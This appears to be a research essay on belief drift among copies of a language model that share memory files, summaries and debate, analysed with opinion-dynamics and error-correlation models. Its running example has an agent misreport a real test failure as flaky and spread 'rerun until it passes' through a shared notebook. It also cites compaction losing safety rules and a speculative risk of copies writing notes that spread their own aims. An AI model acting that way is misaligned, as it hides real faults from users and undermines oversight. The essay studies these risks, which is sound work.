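# How belief drift spreads when many copies of a model pool experiences

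## What copies of a model share, and what it means for their beliefs to drift

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and usually freezes before customers use the model. The developer can run thousands of sessions at once, each of which is a copy, or instance, of the model. One copy may review a contract while another repairs a website. All the copies have the same weights, but each has its own context, all the text it can read while producing its next output. The context includes the instructions at the start of the session, the user's messages, any files the copy has opened and everything it has written so far.

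Every output depends on both the weights and the context. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Two copies with the same opening instructions can therefore diverge at the first draw, and from then on their contexts differ. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let a model start reasoning about a case, branched it into instances and questioned each one separately. Beliefs changed enough during the reasoning that an observer sometimes has to distinguish what one instance believes from what the model believes in general.

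Copies diverge further as they work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on long programming and machine-learning tasks, where a single run produced several hundred thousand tokens on average. None of that text changes the weights. According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, each session by default starts with a fresh context, and whatever the copy has built up disappears when the session ends. One copy's experience can reach another only if something carries text between their sessions, or if the model's developer later trains the model on that experience.

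### How one copy's experience reaches another

Direct messages are the narrowest channel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's programming tool in which a lead session starts several teammates. Each teammate has its own context and does not receive the lead's conversation history. Teammates message each other by name, and only the named recipient receives the message, so reaching everyone requires a separate message to each. A message stays in the recipient's context until the session ends or a summary replaces it. The software labels each message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user, so a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf.

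Shared files and code last longer. A team's task list stays on disk after the session ends, and a resumed session picks it up. Program code lasts until somebody changes it, and every copy that works on the project can read it. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts codebases and workplace chat as a form of long-term memory for this reason, even though people keep them for other purposes.

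Memory files are meant to carry lessons into later sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts every session by loading instructions that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. Every session on the same code repository loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes. Both the instructions and the notes last until someone edits them. The model treats them as context rather than enforced rules, and it may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

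A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. Every session with the skill installed loads its name and description, and a copy opens the rest only if the task seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. Other copies that open the skill then get instructions based on that copy's experience.

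Larger collections do not fit in a model's context, so copies search them for what they need. Developers can attach one of Anthropic's memory stores to many sessions. Each session can read and write by default, and one session's changes reach the others that share the store. The entries remain after the sessions end. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that a log identifies which agent and session produced each memory, so a developer can trace a bad entry and roll it back. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes an assistant for team chat channels that shares its notes from any public channel across the whole workspace. In a private channel, it can read the workspace notes but saves its own separately.

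Who can rewrite a memory store matters as much as who can read it. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast a fixed store, where a bad retrieval spoils one step, with a store that agents keep revising, where errors can accumulate. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes the note to "likes spicy food", another changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. Large-scale rewriting is already a product feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns across agents and reorganises their memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review its changes first.

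A copy passes information to its later self through summaries. When a long job fills the context, the software performs compaction, replacing the older turns of the conversation with a summary that the model writes (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). The session continues from that summary, which the next compaction summarises again. Rules can be lost in the process. Salle and colleagues tested this with a programming task that had three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. The agents' progress survived better because they could reread their files. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a steeper loss on a different set of rules. Sonnet 4.6 retained 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% by the fifth, even though the prompt asked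 it to keep them. If a copy writes to a shared notebook after such a loss, the other copies get its lessons without the rules that once limited those lessons.

Later training on logs reaches the most copies and lasts longest. Redwood Research describes a possible system in which a developer retrains the model every few days on recent code, conversations and events. Every copy that starts from the new weights is then affected without having to read anything, for as long as the developer keeps those weights. Training directly on what the copies wrote could pass on a particular lesson, but if human feedback determines which behaviour to reinforce, a copy has no intended way to pass knowledge to its successors.

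### What counts as a belief, and as drift

A belief, in the sense that matters here, is what a copy states or acts on when someone asks or tests it. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, make this exact. Let x be a question, y an answer, c the context that has accumulated and ∅ an empty context. A shift in stated belief is a change in the probability of the answers:

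p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

A shift in behaviour has the same form, with an action a in place of the answer:

p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c)

They measure drift by asking a model a question, letting it debate, read or do research, and then asking the question again. For stated beliefs, the model picks one of two positions or gives a rating from 0 to 100. For behaviour, it chooses an action that implies a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implies some support for veganism. The changes can be large. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate.

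Smolin and Wilder tested whether "belief" is more than a label for a collection of separate answers. They used 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, z ranked the remaining responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models state in words were also fairly good measurements of z, which makes it easier to track drift by asking the models directly.

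Statements and actions can still come apart. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder use the rule

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

When β is positive, the model becomes more likely to act as z rises, and α and β determine the level of belief at which acting becomes more likely than not. This threshold varies between decisions. For example, a copy might delete a file only when it is 90% sure that nobody needs it. A context that raises its belief from 45% to 60% reverses its answer to "is this file useless?" but doesn't change what it does. A rise from 85% to 95% leaves the answer the same but leads the copy to delete the file. Geng and colleagues attribute the gap between answers and actions to other influences on action, such as the demands of the task and safety constraints. Whatever the cause, a study that relies only on questions can miss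 a change in behavior.

Belief drift is a lasting change from a model's trained values, which are the beliefs and dispositions that a fresh copy shows before any deployment experience enters its context. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as following rules or breaking them. A fresh copy may answer the same question differently on two tries, so a researcher has to ask several times before calling a difference drift. Adding text to the context can also disturb a model, whatever the text says. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measures how stored notes about a user alter a model's reasoning on open-ended questions, and it uses irrelevant notes as a control. The effect of the notes about the user was clearly distinguishable from that of the irrelevant notes.

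It is harder to show that a shift is lasting. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after the reading or debate and did not test how long they survived. While the weights stay frozen, a change can outlast its session only through text that later copies read, and a copy without that text starts from the trained values again. After training on logs, even a fresh copy would contain the change, so a researcher would have to compare it with the older weights to see any drift.

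Drift in this sense is not always a mistake. If a copy learns from a note that a project has moved to a new address, its beliefs differ from a fresh copy's, but they are correct. Developers add memory so that models can learn this way, and Anthropic reports that agents at the Japanese company Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with it. However, copies can also pick up false lessons from memory.

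### Ten copies and one wrong lesson

Suppose ten copies of one model maintain the software of an online shop. Each copy reads a shared notebook before starting work and adds to it afterwards. The payment test sometimes fails because of a real fault that appears only under heavy traffic. One copy reruns the test, sees it pass and writes: "Payment test is unreliable. Rerun until it passes." The note records a false belief about the test and encourages a disposition to ignore warnings. The main question is whether the other nine copies, and those that start next week, will return to the view of a fresh copy, settle on a different one, or move further and further away.

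If most of them ignore the failing test a month later, the notebook may have spread the belief, or each copy may have rerun the test and drawn the same wrong conclusion on its own. The second explanation is quite likely among copies with the same weights, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, ten agreeing notes may contain little more evidence than one. A solo control can test whether the notebook mattered. In it, the same ten copies do the same work for the same number of rounds without any contact. If they still end up ignoring the test, the notebook was not needed to produce the result.

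The copies may also have influenced each other. For example, a copy that would have investigated the failure might read the note and decide not to. Any difference between the connected group and the solo control comes from the connection, and formal models of opinion change mostly describe this kind of influence.

Part of that gap may arise because some notes get copied more than others. "Rerun until it passes" is short and saves work. A careful, accurate note about traffic levels is long, so whoever condenses the notebook may cut it even though no one has argued against it. Compaction already has a bias of this kind. Salle and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In an essay, Redwood Research raises a more worrying possibility, that a copy with long-term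 aims of its own would have a motive to write notes that pass those aims on. Redwood calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear example. Selection can equally favour the truth, if copies delete advice that fails them. To separate selection from persuasion, an experimenter could plant competing notes in equal numbers, count how many of each survive, and ask readers what they believe.

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a fresh copy assigns a 20% probability to the belief that the failing test does not point to a real fault, and the copy that wrote the note now assigns it 80%. If the other nine copies are still at 20%, the average over all ten is 26%, six percentage points above the baseline.

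| Outcome | Average belief over four rounds | What could happen in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| The error cancels | 26%, 23%, 21%, 20% | Other copies add entries that contradict the note, and readers discount it |
| The error persists | 26%, 26%, 26%, 26% | The copies meet at the average of their views, and nobody examines the test again |
| The error grows | 26%, 38%, 55%, 75% | Each reader reruns the test, sees it pass and adds a confirming note |

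In symbols, the group's drift at time t is the average gap between its N copies and a fresh one:

D(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(y | x, cᵢ(t)) − p(y | x, ∅)]

Here cᵢ(t) is the context of copy i at time t. Drift cancels if D(t) returns to zero, persists if D(t) settles at another value, and grows if D(t) keeps moving away from zero. The spread between copies needs measuring too, because if five copies move up by 20 points and five move down by 20, D(t) is zero even though every copy has drifted. If one copy finds the real fault and the others accept its report, the average falls towards 0%. This also counts as drift from the baseline, although the group is now better informed than a fresh copy.

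Lam and colleagues bound how far the notebook itself can drift. If each rewriting adds at most ε of error, T rewritings add at most T·ε. If someone checks the notebook against an untouched original record after every N rewritings, the new error stays within N·ε however long the work continues, plus whatever each check leaves uncorrected. The actual error could be smaller, since errors in opposite directions would partly offset each other. The second bound also assumes that the check works, which for the ten copies would require logs of the payment test that none of them had rewritten.

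## When averaging opinions removes errors and when it does not

Suppose three of the ten copies that maintain the shop's software vote on whether the failing payment test points to a real fault. Each copy is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three copies are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A vote among nine such copies is right 90.1% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right more than 99.99%.

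The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on voters who follow an opinion leader, lists the theorem's assumptions. The voters choose between exactly two options, are equally competent, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Neither the other voters nor anything outside the group influences them. Under these conditions, a wrong majority quickly becomes unlikely as the group grows. If each of n voters is right with probability p, the probability of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026).

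The theorem also implies that when each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, adding copies makes the majority less accurate. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Most copies could easily be wrong about the payment test, because a copy that reruns it will usually see it pass.

Averaged numerical estimates also improve with group size, though more slowly. Suppose each copy's estimate has an error with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the errors are independent, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and the average of n estimates has variance s²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the remaining error, is s/√n. With s = 10, the average of 100 estimates has a standard error of 1.

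The same arithmetic applies to drift if we measure error from the fresh copy's view instead of from the truth. If each copy's work shifts its beliefs up or down at random, the average over 100 copies stays close to the fresh copy's view. But if all 100 have read the same misleading note, the average shifts with them.

### Errors that copies share

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 when one copy's error gives no information about another's and 1 when the errors are always equal. The variance of the average then has a contribution from each copy and one from each pair:

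variance = (1/n²) [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

For n = 100, s = 10 and r = 0.3, this is 100 × 0.307 = 30.7, so the standard error is about 5.5 instead of 1. Almost all of the possible improvement comes from the first few copies:

| Number of copies | Standard error, r = 0 | Standard error, r = 0.3 | Standard error, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
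| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language models as traders in financial markets, splits this variance into two parts. Adding agents shrinks the first part, (1 − r)s²/n, but does not change the second, r s². The same loss can be expressed as the effective number of independent copies, n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This number is about 3.3 for the 100 copies with r = 0.3, and it never exceeds 1/r, however many copies join.

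Majority voting similarly loses its advantage as voters become more correlated, although the pairwise correlation r alone doesn't determine how often a majority of three is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, therefore adds an assumption about how the probability of a correct answer varies between questions. Under this assumption, if each voter is right with probability p, the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ at r = 0 to p at r = 1. With p = 0.7, it is 78.4% for independent voters, 73.2% at r = 0.3 and 70.4% at r = 0.7, only 0.4 percentage points above a single voter.

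Averaging does not reduce a bias that all copies share. If every copy overestimates by b on average, the expected squared error of the group's average is b² + s²/n_eff. With b = 5, s = 10 and 100 copies whose remaining errors are independent, the expected squared error is 25 + 1 = 26, so the typical error is about 5.1. With a million such copies, it would still be about 5.0.

For copies of one model, correlation and bias are largely the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that copies with the same prompt and no contact draw their answers independently from a single distribution. On any one question, their answers scatter around the model's typical answer, which may be wrong. The correlation appears only when a researcher looks across many questions and finds that the copies succeed on the same ones and fail on the same ones. If p_k is the probability that a copy answers question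 k correctly and p̄ is the average over all questions, then

r = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. A single copy is right 70% of the time, and the correlation r between two copies' correctness is 0.57. A vote among very many copies gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy is about 75%. Someone who knew only the 70% figure and assumed the copies' errors were independent would expect the vote to be right nearly 100% of the time.

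Voting among unconnected copies produces the model's most common answer. This helps against drift because it removes random departures from the trained view, but if that view is mistaken, voting restores the mistake.

Correlation also weakens the use of one copy to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. They both accept the same false claim at a rate of

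p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.7, both accept 7.3%, so the second checker accepts nearly three quarters of the false claims that the first one accepts.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 different models rather than copies of one. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even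 when their companies and architectures differed. These percentages can't be used as r in the variance formula because they cover only cases where both models are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither in each of 1,000 pairs. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with roughly 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated that differences in item difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or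 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

Copies of one model make even more similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Without any contact, copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 between different models. The researchers then let copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other in a simulated market. Whether 5 or 40 copies took part, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was no more accurate than a single copy. The choice of questions may have raised the correlation, since models learn many misconceptions from similar text.

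Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.78, when 13 open models answered mathematics and knowledge questions. Increasing the number of voters from 2 to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. They also gave ten of the models Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. The models' consistent biases on individual questions made up 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. In 57% of cases, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the reference answer, but the average did so in only 33%.

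These models had at most 20 billion parameters and were mostly prompted to answer before explaining. The leading models of 2025 made fewer mistakes but repeated them just as consistently. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered each of 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times. It gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of them, and voting corrected none of its errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 errors.

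Training seems to cause part of this similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They attribute the increase to the training concentrating every copy's answers on the same preferred response. If they are right, the stage of training that gives a model much of its consistent character also makes its copies worse at correcting one another.

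Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning before answering, keeping their weights the same. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one mathematics benchmark, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of problems that the model got wrong on most attempts fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting captured about the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement on that benchmark with or without reasoning.

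Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, measured a lower correlation in the two models that always reasoned first, 0.66 against 0.81 for the others. Both results can hold. Reasoning may leave copies divided between the right answer and a wrong one, which lowers the correlation in correctness, while the copies that go wrong increasingly choose the same wrong answer. The comparison between models is also weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways.

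Attempts to make copies more independent have had modest results. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but accuracy did not clearly change. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a similar attempt, giving copies of one model different problem-solving strategies in a mathematics competition, did not work, and that choosing a stronger model mattered far more than any change to the prompts.

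Mixing models can help more, but lower correlation is not valuable on its own. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation task, five different models together had 26% less error than their average member and beat the best of them, but on questions settled by a vote, mixed groups did worse than their strongest member. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models and classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. It depended more on the individual error rates than on the correlation.

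If the measured correlations held at any group size, they would imply these limits:

| Agents and task | Average error correlation | Most independent agents they could be worth (1/r) |
|---|---|---|
| Different models judging sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Different models on misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Copies of one model on misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.5 |
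| Copies of one model on mathematics and knowledge (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.78 | 1.3 |

### Averaging round after round

Language models tend to conform, so copies that read each other's output can end up with more correlated errors than they started with. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calculates the correlation r from how often two agents agree after communicating, and lets it vary with group size as r = cN^(−β). If β is zero, the effective number of independent agents can't exceed 1/c, however many join. If β is positive, larger groups are less correlated and the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the group itself if β is below 1.

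To follow opinions through several rounds, a model needs a rule for who listens to whom. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest one in 1974. Each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, usually including its own, and does so again in every round:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions at round t, and the entry W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights in each row add up to 1 and do not change between rounds.

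Take three copies, A, B and C. Both of the others read A, while B and C never read each other:

| Reader | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three opinions converge to a weighted average of their starting values. The weights, v, measure each copy's influence and satisfy v = vW. For A this means v_A = 0.6v_A + 0.5v_B + 0.5v_C. Since the three influences add up to 1, the solution is v_A = 5/9 and v_B = v_C = 2/9. If A starts out 80% confident that the payment test is unreliable and the others start at 20%, all three end at 53%. If B starts at 80% instead, and the others at 20%, all three end at 33%. The plain average of the starting values is 40% in both cases.

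An agent can also have influence indirectly. In an example from *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010), agent 1 averages the views of agents 2 and 3, agent 2 adopts agent 1's view, and agent 3 adopts agent 2's. The influences of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Only agent 2 uses agent 1's view directly, but agents 1 and 3 both use agent 2's, so agent 1 has as much influence as agent 2.

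Consensus of this kind requires that every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through others, and that opinions do not cycle. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's latest opinion will swap views forever. Once opinions settle, they stay fixed in the model. The average opinion, weighted by influence, stays the same throughout. If each round adds zero-mean noise, this average becomes a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value.

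Golub and Jackson asked when the consensus is also correct. In their model, each agent's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that agent's error remains in the consensus.

The condition is simpler when reading is mutual and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads, because an agent's influence is then proportional to its number of connections. Suppose each of 99 copies gives equal weight to itself and a central copy, and the central copy gives equal weight to all 100. Counting each copy's link to itself, the central copy has 100 of the 298 connections, so its influence is about 34%. With 1,000 copies its influence would still be about a third, so adding copies would never average away the central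 copy's error.

More generally, a small group prevents the others from reaching the truth if everyone's direct or indirect attention to it stays above some minimum as the network grows. Golub and Jackson also show that a network reaches the truth if no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives and small groups pay enough attention to the rest of the network. Quick agreement is not evidence that these conditions hold, because the speed of convergence is unrelated to its accuracy.

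For copies of a model, the independent starting errors are the weak point of this result. If all the copies share a bias b, they agree on the truth plus b, even when their influence is perfectly equal. The variance formula extends to unequal influence by replacing 1/n with the sum of the squared influences:

variance = s² (r + (1 − r) Σ v_i²)

With s = 10 and independent errors, the central copy raises the standard error of the 100 copies' average from 1 to 3.4. At r = 0.3, it raises it only from 5.5 to 6.2, because the correlated errors already account for most of it. Changing who reads whom therefore helps a group with independent errors more than a group of near-identical copies. Who reads whom still matters in the second group if one copy has had an unusual experience, because a new lesson carries 34% of the weight if it comes from the central copy and less than 1% if it comes from any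 other.

### Counting the same evidence twice

DeGroot's rule is sound in the first round if the agents' observations are independent and have normally distributed errors, because the best estimate is then a weighted average in which more precise observations count for more. From the second round on, the opinions an agent hears already include its own earlier opinion and observations that have reached it by other routes. An agent should discount these repeats, but DeGroot's agents keep using the original weights.

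DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, call this failure persuasion bias. It makes an agent's influence depend on its connections as well as its accuracy, so a well-placed agent with poor information can outweigh a better-informed one that few others hear. They also showed that a finite group pools its information optimally only if the weights satisfy a very exact condition. Golub and Jackson's result is more hopeful because they use a weaker standard, which allows a group to waste information as long as the error disappears as the group grows without limit.

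Repetition does more harm when agents treat messages as evidence to add up. Suppose a copy starts out 20% confident that the payment test is unreliable (odds of 1 to 4), and A's note is strong enough evidence to double those odds. If the copy counts the note once, it reaches 33%. If B and C have repeated A's claim in their own notes and the copy counts all three as separate observations, the odds double three times and it reaches 67%, even though nobody has run the test again. A log that identifies the author of each entry would not reveal the problem unless B and C also said where they got the claim.

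### When agents keep part of their starting opinion

DeGroot's agents have no lasting commitment to their original views. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added one in the 1990s. Agent i has a susceptibility L_i between 0 and 1, and updates as follows:

x_i(t+1) = L_i Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + (1 − L_i) x_i(0)

With L_i = 1 this is DeGroot's rule, and with L_i = 0 the agent never moves. For values in between, the starting opinion works as an anchor that pulls equally hard in every round. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities and I the identity matrix, opinions normally settle at

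x* = (I − ΛW)⁻¹ (I − Λ) x(0)

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the agents usually end up closer together than they began, but not in full agreement. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) reports that this is the only model of its kind whose predictions researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people. That assessment comes partly from Friedkin, one of the model's creators.

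A small change in susceptibility can decide whether one stubborn agent takes over. Take ten agents that give equal weight to all ten opinions. One never moves from 1, and the other nine start at 0 with the same susceptibility L. By symmetry the nine always share one opinion, x. When it stops changing,

x = L(0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.1L / (1 − 0.9L)

| Susceptibility L | Opinion of the nine after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
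|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without an anchor, the nine agents eventually adopt the stubborn agent's opinion completely. An anchor with only 10% of the weight more than halves the stubborn agent's final effect, because it acts in every round against influence that would otherwise accumulate. The two cases look almost the same in the early rounds, so a short experiment could easily miss the difference.

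The effect of group size also depends on whether agents are anchored to their initial opinions. If one agent among 100 never moves from 1 and the others have L = 1, they all end at 1, but take 69 rounds to get halfway. With L = 0.9, they stop at 0.08. For copies of a model, the stubborn agent could be a note that every copy reads and none is allowed to edit. A larger group weakens the note's effect if fresh copies start from their trained values and retain some pull towards them, but only delays it if they have no such pull.

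Choosing stubborn agents carefully can sway a network more than picking one at random. Ristache and colleagues looked for small sets of agents to turn into "stooges" with fixed opinions, so as to shift the network's median opinion. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, and so is guaranteeing a good approximation. Their practical methods still often swayed the outcome on real network data by using a small fraction of the agents.

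### What averaging cannot do

In both models, no opinion leaves the range of the starting opinions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each new opinion lies between the lowest and highest of the opinions that go into it. In DeGroot's model, those are the opinions of the previous round. Friedkin and Johnsen's model adds the agent's own starting opinion, which is also within the range. So if all opinions are within the range in one round, they will be in the next.

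If nine of the ten copies start at 20% and one at 80%, no copy can go above 80% by averaging. If all ten start at 20%, they stay there. Averaging can spread one copy's error to the rest, and it can preserve an error they all started with, but it cannot create a view more extreme than any that a copy already held. Movement beyond the starting range needs another cause, such as new evidence, evidence that agents count more than once, or a pull towards something outside the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) states the range property for several opinions at once and proposes such a pull because some of the language models tested did leave the range.

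Separate camps are also hard to sustain in the models described so far. DeGroot's agents end up agreeing completely whenever they are sufficiently connected, and Friedkin and Johnsen's disagree in the end only because they keep giving weight to their starting opinions. In 2002, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause offered another explanation for lasting disagreement. In their bounded-confidence model, an agent averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of its own. Suppose six copies start at 20%, 25%, 30%, 70%, 75% and 80%. If each listens only to views within 15 percentage points of its own, they form one camp at 25% and another at 75%, and stay there. If the distance is 50 points, the copies in the middle hear both sides and all six end at 50%.

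The range property holds here too, so the camps can be no further apart than the two most distant starting opinions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) mentions later models in which agents also amplify one another's views or move away from opinions they dislike. These behaviours can produce extreme polarisation, which averaging alone cannot.

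## Debate among identical copies: belief that wanders without improving

DeGroot's agents exchange exact opinions, so copies that all start 60% confident in an answer stay 60% confident. Language models exchange answers instead, and a copy that gives one answer 60% of the time gives other answers 40% of the time. In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, often for several rounds. A vote usually settles the group's answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modelled this process in *Debate or Vote* to find out whether the exchange itself helps. In their model, the beliefs of identical copies wander from round to round, but on average they get no closer to the right answer.

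### How the model works

An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like counts of past votes. The lists (3, 2) and (30, 20) both give the first answer 60% of the support, but new votes change the second list less. Call the numbers α₁ to α_K and their total S. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent draws a set of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of probabilities that add up to 1. On average, answer k gets α_k/S, and the draws vary less when S is large.
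2. It draws one answer from those probabilities. Over both steps together, the chance of answer k is α_k/S.
3. It reads the answers of its neighbours, which include its own, and adds 1 to the matching number for each of them.

Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. The theorem has one condition: the average belief of the agents it reads must equal its own. The expected number of right answers among the n is then n·p, and so

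expected new belief = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

The belief is therefore a martingale. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour can end up almost anywhere, but its expected value never changes.

Identical copies meet the condition if every copy reads every answer, because they all add the same counts and stay identical. A single agent that keeps rereading its own answers also meets it. The condition can fail when copies read different neighbours. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, three agents stand in a line, each with counts (1, 1), and only the first answers correctly. Their beliefs become 50%, 40% and 25%. The first agent and its neighbour now average 45%, so the first agent's expected belief in the next round is below 50%. On average, its belief moves towards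 its neighbour's, whichever answer is right.

### Five copies that start at 60%

Suppose five copies debate whether the shop's failing payment test points to a real fault, and that it does. Each copy starts with counts (3, 2) and reads all five answers. If C of the answers are right, every copy's new belief is (3 + C)/10.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief of all five copies |
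|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% |

The mean is still 0.6, and the standard deviation is √(5 × 0.6 × 0.4)/10, or about 0.11. The copies treat the five answers as evidence about the payment test, but the answers add noise and no new information, because each copy drew its answer from a belief they all already had.

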